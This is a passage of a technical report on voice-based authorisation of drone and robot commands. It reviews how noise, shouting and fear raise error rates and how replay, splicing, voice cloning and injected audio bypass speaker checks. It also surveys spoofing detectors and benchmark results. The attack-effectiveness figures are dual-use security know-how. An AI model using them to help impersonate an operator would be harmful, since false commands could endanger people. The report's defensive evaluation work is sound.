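Continuous noise does the most damage. Barking dogs raised refusals only from 5% to 8%, presumably because most of the speech fell between barks. The wide range for telephone sampling suggests that the choice of system matters a great deal. Barahona and colleagues found that training can reduce the problem. A model trained only on telephone-quality speech did well on NIST's calls but had an EER of 2.4% on VoxCeleb1. Adding the original high-quality recordings to its training lowered that to 1.7% and left the NIST result almost unchanged. An operator who may use either a console microphone or a radio should still enrol on both.

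Illness and ageing are harder to study because doing so requires recordings of the same person in different states, sometimes years apart. Kamel and colleagues' benchmark includes age groups and people with speech disorders, but it compares different people, so it cannot measure how much one operator's voice changes. Frequent enrolment avoids much of the uncertainty. The GE Aviation design makes a new voiceprint for every flight, which would reflect the effects of a cold if the pilot already had it while taxiing.

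### Shouting and fear in an emergency

An operator in an emergency is likely to be frightened and may well shout. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech*, a 2025 review, found that average pitch rose under stress in 15 of 19 studies. The figures for fear in the table come from actors, and five of the 12 models were not specifically trained to tell speakers apart. The absolute error rates are therefore probably higher than a good modern system would produce, but the direction of the effect is still clear.

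Enrolling speakers with shouted samples makes shouted commands easier to verify. López-Espejo and colleagues measured an EER of 9.9% when they compared shouts with shouts, and 21.8% when they compared shouts with normal speech. They also found that shouting shifts different people's embeddings in a similar way, so they could estimate the shift and subtract it, which lowered the 21.8% to 17.7%. A few shouted enrolment samples seem simpler and more effective. Fear is more difficult, because Kamel and colleagues still measured an EER of 19.1% when they compared fearful speech with fearful speech, and no organisation can easily record its operators in real fear, although a realistic drill might come close.

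Developers also lack emotional speech for training. *Improving speaker verification robustness with synthetic emotional utterances* (2024) reports that training on artificial examples reduced the EER for emotional speech by 1% to 4% of its previous value. This would lower an EER of 25.6% to about 24.7% at best.

An EER understates the danger for a real operator because researchers find a new threshold for each condition, while a working system usually keeps the old one. In a hypothetical example, an operator's scores average 0.80, impostors' scores average 0.45, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08. A threshold of 0.65 refuses about 3% of the operator's commands. If shouting lowers the operator's average to 0.60, the EER rises to about 17%, but that figure assumes a threshold of 0.525. At the unchanged threshold of 0.65, the system refuses about 73% of the operator's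 shouted commands.

Emergencies also combine these changes, and testing each one separately may not predict the total. The simplest forecast adds the increases:

EER(both) = EER(first) + EER(second) − EER(neither).

Kamel and colleagues tested this for emotion combined with noise. For models trained to recognise speakers, the actual EER averaged only 0.9 percentage points above the predicted EER, but individual combinations ranged from 5.9 points below the prediction to 13.9 above. It is unclear from their records whether every comparison used matching recordings, so some of the spread may come from how the test was run.

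Jung and colleagues' results give a rough second example. One of their conventional systems had an EER of 1.0% on full clips, 4.3% on one-second commands, and 5.3% on full recordings made with distant microphones in noisy, echoing rooms. If the two increases simply added together, the EER for one-second commands in such rooms would be 8.6%. The measured rate was 17.5%, about twice as high, although the clean and noisy recordings came from different collections. Before relying on a voice check for emergencies, an organisation should therefore fix the threshold and then test the system with its own operators shouting the actual commands through the equipment they would use, in the noise they would face.

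## Replayed, converted and synthetic voices

The error rates so far are for impostors who speak in their own voices, but someone who wants a drone to obey a false order will try to sound like the operator. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) mentions a case in which attackers cloned operators' voices in vehicle control centres and issued false commands that altered traffic management. The account is second-hand, and the commands may have deceived people rather than passed a voice check.

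Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*, classify voice attacks partly by whether the attacker can choose the words. This matters for commands because a recording of the operator saying "Hover" is little use to someone who wants the drone to land. The table also lists what the attacker must obtain and what reaches the verifier.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What reaches the verifier | Free choice of words? |
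|---|---|---|---|
| Human mimicry | A person who can imitate the operator | Live speech from the wrong person | Yes |
| Replay | A recording of the operator giving the command | The operator's real voice, from an earlier time | No |
| Splicing | Recordings that contain the command's words or sounds | Pieces of the operator's real speech in a new order | Within what the pieces allow |
| Voice conversion | A sample of the operator's voice and someone to speak the command | Another person's words in an imitation of the operator's voice | Yes |
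| Text-to-speech cloning | A sample of the operator's voice and the command as text | Entirely synthetic speech | Yes |
| Adversarially altered audio | Some means of learning how this verifier or a similar one scores speech | Speech with small changes calculated to raise the score | Usually |
| Injection | Access to the signal behind the microphone | Any of the above as data, with no sound in the room | Depends on the audio |

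Injection is a way into the system that an attacker can combine with any kind of fake voice. *Audio-Visual Biometric Recognition and Presentation Attack Detection* (Mandalapu, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an ISO/IEC diagram of nine points where a biometric system can be attacked, only one of which is the sensor. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) lists the microphone and the transmission path behind it among the most vulnerable points. An attacker who can change the final score or decision does not need a voice sample.

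*A Continuous Liveness Detection System for Text-independent Speaker Verification* (2021) covers attacks in which someone replaces their own speech with a recording before or during transmission. When an operator commands a drone by radio, the transmission path includes the radio link.

### How well each kind of attack works

On present evidence, human mimicry is the weakest of these attacks. Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019), in *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification*, asked six untrained volunteers to imitate celebrities. For each volunteer, software had picked the most similar voices from 7,365 public ones, along with some dissimilar voices for comparison. Imitation did not generally bring the volunteers' scores closer to the celebrities', and did not help at all when the two voices were already alike. The volunteers changed their speaking rate considerably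 but their pitch only modestly.

Searching for a similar voice helped the attacker more than imitating it, because voices that one system rated as similar also tended to score as similar on another. An attacker who wants to command a particular drone cannot choose a target from thousands of people, although a long list of authorised operators would offer some choice. Professional imitators may do better than volunteers, but Sahidullah and colleagues describe the studies as small and their results as mixed.

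Replay is far more effective. In older tests that Sahidullah and colleagues summarise, verifiers accepted between 69% and 93% of replayed speech. With splicing, an attacker doesn't need a recording of the exact command. In an early test, joining recorded digits raised the false acceptance rate from 1% to 89% for men's voices and from 5% to 100% for women's.

Those verifiers are long obsolete, but splicing still works. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of fake speech made by 32 methods. In its tests, a modern verifier had an EER of 5.2% against ordinary impostors and 32.1% against the fakes in the main test set. The most effective method, an old one that assembles sentences from short pieces of the victim's real speech, raised the EER to 49.8%. At that level, the verifier is about as likely to accept a fake as genuine speech. The researchers could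 hear the joins, so a colleague listening on the same channel might notice a fake that the software accepts.

Text-to-speech cloning came next, with equal error rates of 27.5% to 44.6%, followed by voice conversion at 10.0% to 21.1%. Converted speech starts from another person's recording and presumably keeps some of that person's characteristics.

Adversarial changes made these fakes stronger, raising the EER for one conversion method from 10.0% to 29.3%, even though the attackers had calculated the changes against a different verifier. However, Wang and colleagues supplied all their audio as digital files, and small changes may be lost when the audio is played through a loudspeaker in a room. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial audio often fails when played aloud, whereas *Securing AI Agents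 in Cyber-Physical Systems* cites successes. Cloned speech is the more dependable attack on a microphone because it doesn't rely on such fine detail.

*Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) describes an impersonation attack that requires no recording of the victim, only the similarity scores that a verifier returns. This attack is relatively easy to hinder, because a command system can accept or refuse a speaker without revealing the scores.

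### Why a better copy gets a higher score

The weakness comes from the matcher's training, which rewards similar embeddings for the same person whatever the words, microphone or room. Ordinary training sets contain no imitations of real people's voices, so the network learns to ignore much of what does not identify the speaker, which can include the faint traces that a loudspeaker or speech synthesiser leaves.

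The score depends only on the template and the new embedding, and neither records where the sound came from. Suppose again that the operator's voiceprint is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the threshold is 0.75. A crude clone with the embedding (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) scores 0.36 + 0.384 = 0.744, so the system rejects it. A better clone with the embedding (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) scores 0.36 + 0.512 = 0.872, so the system accepts it.

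Developers of synthetic speech measure their progress on almost the same scale that voice checks use. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes one of the standard tests, in which researchers pass the real voice and the clone through a speaker verification model and report the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A developer who improves this figure for legitimate reasons, such as restoring a patient's lost voice, also makes clones that are more likely to pass a voice check.

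A similar overlap probably explains one result from Wenger and colleagues, who tested clones on Resemblyzer, the library that Trusov and colleagues later tried on drone commands. Resemblyzer accepted every clone of speakers from one collection and about half from another, while Microsoft's commercial service accepted 21.5% and 29.5%. Wenger and colleagues suspect that Resemblyzer accepted more clones because the cloning system contained a speaker model trained with the same objective.

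A more accurate matcher responds to smaller differences between voices, so it rejects poor copies more often. An older synthesis method that had fooled a traditional verifier in 90% to 98% of attempts succeeded in at most 11% against the two newer systems that Wenger and colleagues tried. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?*, found the same tendency across eight verifiers from successive periods and 29 attacks. From the oldest verifier to the newest, the EER for ordinary impostors fell from 13.0% to 0.6%, and the average EER for fakes from 36.7% to 11.2%.

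Ordinary errors fell to less than a twentieth of their earlier rate, while errors on fakes fell only to about a third. All 29 attacks came from collections published in 2015 and 2019, and the newer attacks were generally harder to reject. Jung and colleagues conclude that speech generation is improving much faster than speaker verification.

Even a much better matcher would have to accept normal variation in the operator's voice, so it would also accept any clone that stays within that range. Rejecting such a clone requires other evidence, such as signs of synthesis found by a detector.

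### Cloned voices against a strict threshold

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) shows how large the gap between ordinary impostors and clones can be. The researchers trained a verifier with a widely used design, ECAPA-TDNN, on VoxCeleb. They set its threshold to wrongly accept 0.01% of ordinary impostors in development data, or one in 10,000, which is also NIST's limit for government logins.

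The researchers then selected 25 men and 25 women from a collection of Mandarin speech. They trained three freely available systems, two for text-to-speech and one for voice conversion, on 20 minutes of real recordings from each person. Each system produced 20 minutes of fake speech per person, for a total of 1,000 minutes per system. The researchers measured the bypass rate, the share of fakes that the verifier accepted as the imitated person.

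| Source of the fake speech | Bypass rate | Average similarity to the real voice |
|---|---|---|
| First text-to-speech system | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Second text-to-speech system | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Voice conversion system | 43.1% | 0.558 |

In the worst case, the verifier accepted clones more than 8,000 times as often as its setting allowed for ordinary impostors. The systems that produced more similar copies also had higher bypass rates, which fits the argument about the matcher. Hong and colleagues give 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical similarity between two genuine recordings of one person, so the average clone from the second system fell well within that range.

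The paper does not give the threshold, but the table gives enough data for a rough estimate. If each system's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the three rows fit a threshold of about 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would still let through about 42% of the second system's clones. If genuine scores centre on the middle of their typical range, it would also refuse about half of the genuine speech, making a stop command too unreliable for an operator to depend on.

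The 82.7% is a measured result, but the 0.01% is the target to which Hong and colleagues tuned the threshold. They report no separate test of ordinary impostors among the 50 Mandarin speakers. The verifier was trained on a different collection of recordings, and Barahona and colleagues found with NIST's telephone calls that such a change can multiply a verifier's errors. The true rate for ordinary impostors may therefore have been higher than 0.01%, though it would have to be thousands of times higher to reach 82.7%.

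The paper also reports the amount of fake speech, but not the number of verification attempts or how often the verifier rejected genuine speakers. A thousand minutes of speech probably means thousands of attempts per system, so the main uncertainty comes from testing only 50 voices, because bypass rates can vary greatly between people. In one of the tests by Wenger and colleagues, Microsoft's service accepted 47% of clones of women's voices and 8% of clones of men's.

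Hong and colleagues tested the fakes on a verifier they had trained themselves, although the abstract refers to commercial verification systems. They describe no playback through a loudspeaker, so the fakes apparently reached the verifier as digital files. The results therefore apply most directly to an injection attack on a verifier with no spoofing detector. The bypass rates are not IAPAR figures, but even the lowest is about six times the 7% ceiling that NIST recommends for IAPAR. Loudspeaker playback and a spoofing detector would together have to stop most of these fakes to bring the rate below that ceiling.

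### From minutes of speech to seconds

Many attackers would need less than the 20 minutes of speech per person used in that study. Early voice cloning required hours of recordings from one speaker, but by 2021 Wenger and colleagues were limiting their attackers to less than five minutes. The more successful of their two systems could run on five seconds of speech, but few of its clones passed when it had fewer than five recorded sentences. Its success rate stopped rising before it had ten sentences, which amounted to between half a minute and two minutes of speech.

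More recent work has further reduced the amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) tested voice clones made under four conditions, the most limited of which used a single reference sentence. Every clone scored above 0.70 on a recent verification model. Many systems accept genuine speakers at scores in this region, but the clones might still fail a particular check because a score of 0.70 means different things on different models. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* likewise puts the requirement at a few seconds, and the survey by Kamel and colleagues describes a fall from hours to seconds.

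A clone made from twenty minutes of recordings may still be better than one made from a single sentence. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues included in their collection fakes based on samples of up to about 30 seconds and others based on about 20 minutes. The bypass rate of 82.7% should not be read as the success rate of a clone made from a few seconds of speech.

The difference does little to protect someone who gives spoken commands at work. Ten one-second commands provide ten seconds of speech, and radio conversation over a shift could easily contain several minutes.

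Noise in the victim's recordings may offer some protection against cloning. In 2021, even moderate noise reduced the clones' success rate to zero against both Resemblyzer and Microsoft's service. Wang and colleagues later made fakes from audiobooks that volunteers had recorded at home, and many of them still worked. But home recordings are much cleaner than speech beside a running drone, so it is unclear how well current systems can clone a voice recorded there.

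Noise and compression also affect the verifier. When Wang and colleagues compressed real and fake speech as telephone and internet calls do, the equal error rate for fakes rose from 23.1% to 30.2%. A radio link that degrades the operator's voice could therefore make a clone of it harder to detect.

### Does a secret phrase protect the command?

An organisation might try to solve the problem by replacing "Stop" with a phrase that only the operator knows, such as "Copper lantern, stop". If the system checks both the words and the voice, this does help at first. A recording of the operator saying anything else will fail, and a perfect clone is no use to an attacker who doesn't know what it should say. If *p* is the chance that the attacker knows the phrase and *c* the chance that a clone saying it passes, the chance of a successful attack is

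*p* × *c*.

With *p* at 5% and *c* at 82.7%, an attempt succeeds about 4% of the time. Most of that protection comes from the secret.

Unlike a typed password, the phrase can be overheard every time the operator uses it. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) defines a replay attack as covertly recording a genuine access attempt and then playing the recording to the microphone. The recording captures both the phrase and the voice, so whoever makes it can replay it immediately. For everyone who heard the words, *p* rises to 1.

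Changing the phrase defeats that recording but not a clone. Once an attacker learns the new words, the system depends entirely on *c*.

Wenger and colleagues tested cloned voices on WeChat, a messaging and payment app that let users log in by speaking the same eight-digit number each time. Fourteen volunteers gave the researchers their numbers, and the researchers made six clones of each person saying the number. The volunteers played these to their own phones through ordinary loudspeakers. For nine of the fourteen, at least one clone logged in. Despite its age, the result still matters for command microphones because the clones were played through the air and the verifier was a deployed product.

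On average, 1.33 of each person's six clones worked, or about 22%. If every clone had the same independent chance of working, at least one would have worked for about 78% of people (1 − 0.778⁶ ≈ 0.78). The actual figure was 64%, because the successes were concentrated in certain voices. All six clones worked for one volunteer and none worked for five others. An organisation that relies on voice should therefore test clones of every operator's voice, since an average would not show whose is easiest to copy.

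WeChat allowed six voice attempts a day before requiring a password. A limit like this reduces an attacker's chances and would be reasonable for an order that redirects a system. It could be dangerous for a stop command, because an operator whose first few shouts fail because of noise needs to be able to keep trying.

A phrase reserved for emergencies would stay secret longer, since nobody would hear it during normal work. The operator would still have to say it during enrolment and drills and remember it while frightened, and it would need replacing after one real use. An organisation could issue a list of single-use phrases, but much of the security would then depend on who has the list, and a thief with the list and a clone of the operator's voice could give the order.

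The system could instead choose the words and display them when someone wants to give a command. Sahidullah and colleagues note that prompted phrases can reduce the threat from replay. Splicing also becomes harder, unless the system draws from a small vocabulary such as digits. However, the system shows the phrase to anyone who asks for access, including an attacker.

Synthetic speech defeated prompted text long before modern cloning. In an early experiment with 20 speakers that Sahidullah and colleagues describe, a system using such prompts accepted none of the human impostors but more than 70% of the synthetic voices. A short time limit for the reply would once have made this attack harder, but at least one of the cloning systems Wang and colleagues used can generate speech faster than a person could say it.

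## Detecting a spoofed voice

A clone that stays within the operator's normal range will pass a speaker check, so the system needs another component, called a spoofing detector or countermeasure, to judge how the sound was made. This component performs presentation attack detection (PAD), and many versions can also examine fake audio that an attacker injects behind the microphone. It usually needs no voiceprint. It scores a single recording, and by convention a higher score means the speech is more likely to be genuine.

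### Traces of generators, loudspeakers and rooms

Most speech generators first predict a compact description of the sound, often a spectrogram. A vocoder then turns this into a waveform and can leave small regularities that natural speech lacks. Spliced speech is assembled from recordings of real speech, so it has no vocoder traces, but the joins may be detectable.

A recording played aloud has passed through a loudspeaker, a second room and a second microphone. The second room adds echoes to those in the original recording. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two loudspeakers playing the same utterance and found that each weakened the high frequencies in its own pattern, particularly above 4,000 hertz. A telephone-quality radio link removes those frequencies, so a detector behind one would lose part of this evidence.

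Engineers usually train a neural network to find these cues from labelled examples of genuine and spoofed speech, rather than programming them by hand. The network learns whatever separates the two groups, which can include accidents of data collection. Wang and colleagues found that some generators always scaled their output to the same peak volume and that others left unusually short silences at the start and end. A detector could score well on such data by measuring volume or silence, then fail against an attacker who changed either. Wang and colleagues evened out these differences in the development and test recordings of their ASVspoof 5 collection.

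Generator traces do not prove an attack either. Wang and colleagues point out that neural audio compression leaves similar traces on genuine speech, and that neural speech enhancement might do the same. A detector could therefore mistake an operator's voice for a clone if the operator's headset uses such enhancement to suppress machine noise. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) treats it as a fundamental difficulty that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

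### Combining the detector with the speaker check

The simplest arrangement gives each component its own threshold and accepts a command only if it passes both. The wrong refusals then accumulate. If the speaker check refuses 3% of the operator's commands, the detector refuses 5%, and the two err independently, the system refuses

1 − 0.97 × 0.95 = 7.9%.

In the test by Hong and colleagues, a strict speaker check accepted 82.7% of the clones from the most successful generator. By the same reasoning, if a detector accepts a share *d* of those clones, the two checks together accept about 0.827 × *d*. To keep this below the 7% that NIST recommends for the IAPAR, the detector must accept less than about 8.5% of those clones.

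Other systems merge the two results into one score, and the method they use can determine whether a clone is accepted. Suppose a clone gets a speaker score of 5 and a detector score of −2, and the threshold is 1. The average is 1.5, so the system accepts the clone because the close voice match outweighs the evidence of synthesis. If the system takes the lower score instead, the result is −2 and it rejects the clone. One leading team in the ASVspoof 5 competition took the lower score. Another multiplied the speaker score by the detector score raised to the 1,000th power. For detector scores between 0 and 1, this acts almost as a veto, since 0.9999 becomes about 0.90 but 0.99 becomes about 0.00004.

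In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025) keep the speaker detector and the spoof detector separate but train the step that combines them. They got their best results with a non-linear step, which can do more than take a weighted average.

In a good combination of a spoofing detector and a speaker check, each catches some attacks that the other misses. One voice conversion method in the ASVspoof 5 collection was fairly hard for a standard detector, with an EER of 21.0%, but its copies resembled their victims poorly, and a speaker check told them apart with an EER of 10.0%. The combined system handled this method better than it handled any other in the test set.

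### The cost of a detector's errors

An EER does not reflect which error matters more. The detection cost function (DCF) does, in the same way as the weighted cost in the fixed-phrase competition:

DCF = β × miss rate + false acceptance rate.

Here the miss rate is the share of genuine speech that the detector rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of spoofed speech that it accepts. Both depend on the threshold. The weight β is

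β = *C*ₘ(1 − π) / (*C*ₐπ),

where *C*ₘ is the cost of one miss, *C*ₐ the cost of one false acceptance, and π the share of attempts that are spoofed.

ASVspoof 5 weighted misses by a factor β of about 1.9, which reflects both how serious each error is and how often spoofed attempts occur. β can therefore exceed 1 even when a false acceptance is the more serious error. If a false acceptance is ten times as serious as a miss and 5% of attempts are spoofed, β is 0.95 / (10 × 0.05) = 1.9. If half of all attempts are spoofed instead, β falls to 0.1.

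Suppose a detector has a 5% miss rate and a 3% false acceptance rate. Its weighted error is 1.9 × 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.125 when misses have a weight of 1.9, and 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.035 when they have a weight of 0.1. The table compares these results with those for a stricter threshold, using invented error rates.

| Threshold | Misses | False acceptances | Cost at β = 1.9 | Cost at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
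| Moderate | 5% | 3% | 0.125 | 0.035 |
| Strict | 20% | 0.5% | 0.385 | 0.025 |

The moderate threshold is much better at β = 1.9 and slightly worse at β = 0.1. A published cost is therefore of little use in assessing an override until somebody has chosen weights that suit the command.

A complete voice check can make three errors: refusing the operator, accepting an ordinary impostor and accepting a spoof. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, extended the cost to cover all three, and they designed it to work for any way of combining the speaker check and the detector. In the version that ASVspoof 5 used, it is

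a-DCF = α × miss rate + (1 − γ) × impostor acceptance rate + γ × spoof acceptance rate,

with α at about 1.58 and γ at about 0.84. A system that refuses 5% of genuine commands and accepts 1% of impostors and 10% of spoofs costs 0.079 + 0.0016 + 0.084, or about 0.165. Doubling the impostor rate would hardly change the total, while doubling the spoof rate would raise it by half. A system that accepts everything costs exactly 1, which gives a reference point for judging the results.

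Engineers can also train a system to minimise this cost directly, as *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) proposes. With this method, the system's owner sets the balance between convenience and resistance to spoofing before training starts.

### The ASVspoof 5 competition

Fifty-three teams entered the largest public comparison of voice spoofing defences. Wang and colleagues built it on audiobook recordings by almost 2,000 volunteers. The fakes for training came from eight generation methods and those for the final test from sixteen others, so every attack in the test was new to the detectors. No speaker appeared in both the training data and the final test. The test for standalone detectors contained about 139,000 genuine recordings and 542,000 fakes, some of them compressed.

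Teams could enter under two sets of rules. The closed condition restricted them to the organisers' training data, plus one standard collection for the speaker check. The open condition also allowed other data and large models pretrained on huge amounts of ordinary speech, as long as none of this material overlapped with the test data.

The best combined cost was 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open condition, where the next four systems had costs between 0.11 and 0.14. In both conditions the winning team used twelve detectors alongside a single speaker model. Wang and colleagues think this emphasis on detectors suggests that teams had more to gain from resisting spoofs than from recognising speakers better.

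A cost of 0.07 means that the winner refused at most about 4.4% of genuine speech and accepted at most about 8.3% of spoofs, because neither type of error can contribute more than the total. It cannot have reached both limits at once, but the limit for spoofs is still slightly above NIST's 7%. The 0.07 cost also assumes the best possible threshold, which the organisers found afterwards using the correct answers.

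### Why an old method fooled new detectors

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was the old splicing method, which had also been the most effective against a speaker check. All eight training attacks were neural text-to-speech systems that used the same type of vocoder. A detector trained on them could do well by learning the traces that this type of vocoder leaves. Joined pieces of real speech lack those traces, so the detector tended to accept them as genuine.

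The two baseline detectors that Wang and colleagues supplied did worse than chance on this attack, with EERs of 64% and 60%. An EER above 50% means the detector tended to score fakes higher than genuine speech. But software that estimates how good speech sounds, with no training in spoof detection, separated these fakes from genuine speech with an EER of 13%.

In the open condition, the same attack was among the easiest to detect. The large pretrained models had probably learned enough about ordinary speech to detect the joins. There may also be a simpler reason, since earlier ASVspoof collections contain fakes made with the same kind of system and the open rules let teams train on other data. The result shows that broader training can fix a particular weakness, but it does not show that such training prepares a detector for a method nobody has collected yet.

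### Results on other collections

Four of the five leading teams in the open detector competition agreed to run their systems unchanged on samples from five other collections, each with 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings. The table shows the range of EERs across the four systems.

| Test data | Lowest EER | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
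| ASVspoof 2019, generated speech | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, transmitted speech | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed speech | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Public figures, from social media and video sites | 6.9% | 14.7% |

Only one result outside the competition's own data was below 10%, and that was one system's 6.9% on the public figures. The same system had the worst results on two of the other collections, so it was not consistently the best detector.

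The detectors' equal error rates were 1.6 to 6.2 times as high on other collections as on the test with sixteen unfamiliar spoofing methods. The genuine speech in that test came from the same audiobook project as the training data. Short orders on a radio channel differ from audiobooks at least as much as these other collections do. The 10% to 27% range is therefore a better starting estimate for an override than the 3% to 4% range, unless the system's owner trains the detector on local recordings.

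### Good ranking, useless threshold

The best detector in the open condition would have accepted every fake at the preset threshold. For example, a detector that scores every genuine recording 0.9 and every fake 0.1 separates them perfectly, but it accepts them all if the threshold is −0.64.

The competition's official ranking used the minimum DCF, which is calculated at the best threshold for each system, chosen once the scores are known. Wang and colleagues also calculated an actual DCF at a threshold fixed beforehand, −ln β, which is about −0.64 when β is 1.9. That threshold makes sense only for scores calibrated as log-likelihood ratios. The winner's scores looked like probabilities between 0 and 1, so none could fall below the threshold.

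The problem was easy to fix in this case. Converting each score *y* with the formula ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) spread the scores over the right scale and greatly reduced the cost. The threshold then corresponds to a score of about 0.34 on the original scale. The third-placed team had already calibrated its scores and did well at the preset threshold. The organisers encouraged calibration but did not require it, so the winner's failure reflects the rules more than the quality of its detector.

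A detector's threshold is harder to calibrate when the recordings differ from its training data. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained a detector on ASVspoof 5 data and tested it on equal numbers of genuine and fake recordings from other sources. Its EER was 12.5%, so an ideal threshold would have classified 87.5% of them correctly, but the threshold actually used classified 67.6% correctly. Finding the ideal threshold requires knowing which recordings are fake. The owner of a command system doesn't know that during an attack, so 67.6% is closer to the accuracy they would get.

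### Replayed speech

The fakes in ASVspoof 5 were digital files, but an attacker standing near a robot has to play a fake through a loudspeaker. To test what playback does to the traces of synthesis, Müller and colleagues played genuine and synthetic speech in six languages through loudspeakers and recorded it again, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone.

The EER of their best detector rose from 4.7% on the original files to 18.2% on the new recordings. Almost all the additional errors were fakes that now passed as genuine. Depending on the generator, the detector recognised 82% to 100% of the fakes in the original files, but only 41% to 66% after playback. Adding artificial noise to the files changed its accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points for any generator, so poor sound quality alone does not explain the drop. Playback appears to remove or mask the traces the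 detector relied on.

Müller and colleagues then trained the detector on speech altered to sound as if it came from the same rooms and equipment as the test recordings, and its EER fell to 11.0%. The training used measurements from those exact set-ups, so the EER would probably be higher in a new one. An organisation could train a detector this way for its own control room, but it could not know which loudspeaker an attacker would bring.

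Their definition of a fake creates a more basic problem for override commands. They counted a replayed recording of a real person as genuine because they asked whether a human had originally spoken the words. Before retraining, the detector accepted 97.7% of these recordings. Accepting them is correct when a journalist is checking an interview, but a drone needs to reject a recording of an earlier "Stop" played through a loudspeaker.

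*EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) counts any replayed speech as spoofed. Its dataset contains genuine speech, synthetic speech and replayed versions of each, from more than 13,000 speakers. Detectors trained on three older datasets had an average equal error rate (EER) of 48% on EchoFake's harder test, which is close to guessing. The best detector trained on EchoFake had an EER of 0.27% with familiar generators and devices, but 11.9% when the speakers, generators, rooms and devices were all new.

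At that second threshold, the detector's results differed sharply between the classes:

| Recording | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Genuine speech | 88.2% |
| Synthetic speech as a file | 99.7% |
| Synthetic speech, replayed | 97.1% |
| Genuine speech, replayed | 67.6% |

Replayed recordings of a real voice, the oldest and cheapest attack, were the hardest to detect. About one in three went undetected, compared with one in 34 replayed clones. A replayed clone has traces of both the loudspeaker and the voice generator, while a replayed recording has only the loudspeaker's.

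### A detector designed for replay

He and colleagues lowered the EER on the same harder test from 11.9% to 3.05% in November 2026. Their detector learns to judge whether a voice is human or generated and whether it is live or replayed, each independently of the other. To detect replay, it supplements the pretrained model with acoustic measurements that are sensitive to loudspeakers. Without those measurements, the EER was 8.1%. Some of the improvement came from a better pretrained model, since a simpler detector built on the same model reached 7.3%.

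The improvement carried over only partly to other recordings. When He and colleagues ran the detector on the data from Müller and colleagues, its F1 scores were 38% for replayed human speech and 40% for replayed synthetic speech. F1 combines how many examples a detector finds with how often its label is right. Some of these errors would not matter for an override, because the system would refuse the command even if the detector confused one kind of replay with the other. The scores do not show how many errors were of this kind.

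He and colleagues also made a Chinese collection of about 185,000 replayed synthetic utterances, using 22 generators and 90 pairs of playback and recording devices. Their detector, trained on part of this collection and other speech, correctly labelled 97.0% of utterances from unseen generators. Accuracy was lower with unseen devices, at 83.0%, and lowest when both were unseen, at 73.8%.

The owner of a command system has the advantage of knowing which microphone it uses and can train the detector on it. The harder EchoFake test changed both the loudspeaker and the microphone, so it does not show how much a familiar microphone would help. Measuring this for a particular control room would take a few loudspeakers and some staff time.

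### Are detectors gaining on generators?

The fall from 0.28 to 0.07 in ASVspoof 5, often the most striking evidence of progress, compares results under two sets of rules in one competition. It therefore shows the value of large pretrained models and additional data rather than a trend over time. The EchoFake results are better evidence of a trend because the EER on the same test fell to about a quarter of its earlier value in thirteen months, but that test covers only four combinations of devices.

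Newer training data also helps. Wang and colleagues trained one detector design on different collections and measured its EER over fourteen test sets combined. The EER was 21.8% after training on the 2019 data and 15.2% after training on the ASVspoof 5 data. Adding the 2015 data to the ASVspoof 5 data lowered it to 12.7%, but also adding the 2019 data raised it to 14.1%. With the best of these combinations, the EER still ranged from 1.6% on one test set to 25.9% on another.

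King, by contrast, regards fakes from a previously unseen kind of generator as a fundamental problem, and Kamel and colleagues, in their survey, call existing defences largely reactive. The experience of Wang and colleagues supports them. They needed two and a half years to assemble their collection, and they warn that a detector only a few months old may fail against newer generators. The 48% EER on EchoFake shows how badly detectors can perform when both the fakes and the recording conditions have changed.

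Attackers can also target the detector. In the ASVspoof 5 collection, adversarial changes to one kind of synthetic speech raised a baseline detector's EER from 16.4% to 50.0%. The attackers had calculated the changes against the same detector design, so this is close to a worst case. Such attacks weakened the stronger systems in the open condition much less. Those systems had their highest error rates on fakes from an ordinary text-to-speech system that anyone could download.

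Detectors can also miss clips that join a person's real speech to synthetic speech, which an attacker might use to change one word of an order. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* reports that existing detectors failed on a collection of such clips, while one trained on that collection classified over 97% of its clips correctly. The collection has only 12 speakers, all recorded in the same way, so that detector may be less accurate on other recordings.

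Detectors seem to become unreliable when anything important differs from their training data, and a new generator is one such difference. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that detectors simply trail new generators. The leading ASVspoof 5 systems did badly on collections from 2015 to 2021, whose generators were mostly older than the ones those systems had just detected. In tests by He and colleagues, accuracy fell more with new devices than with new generators.

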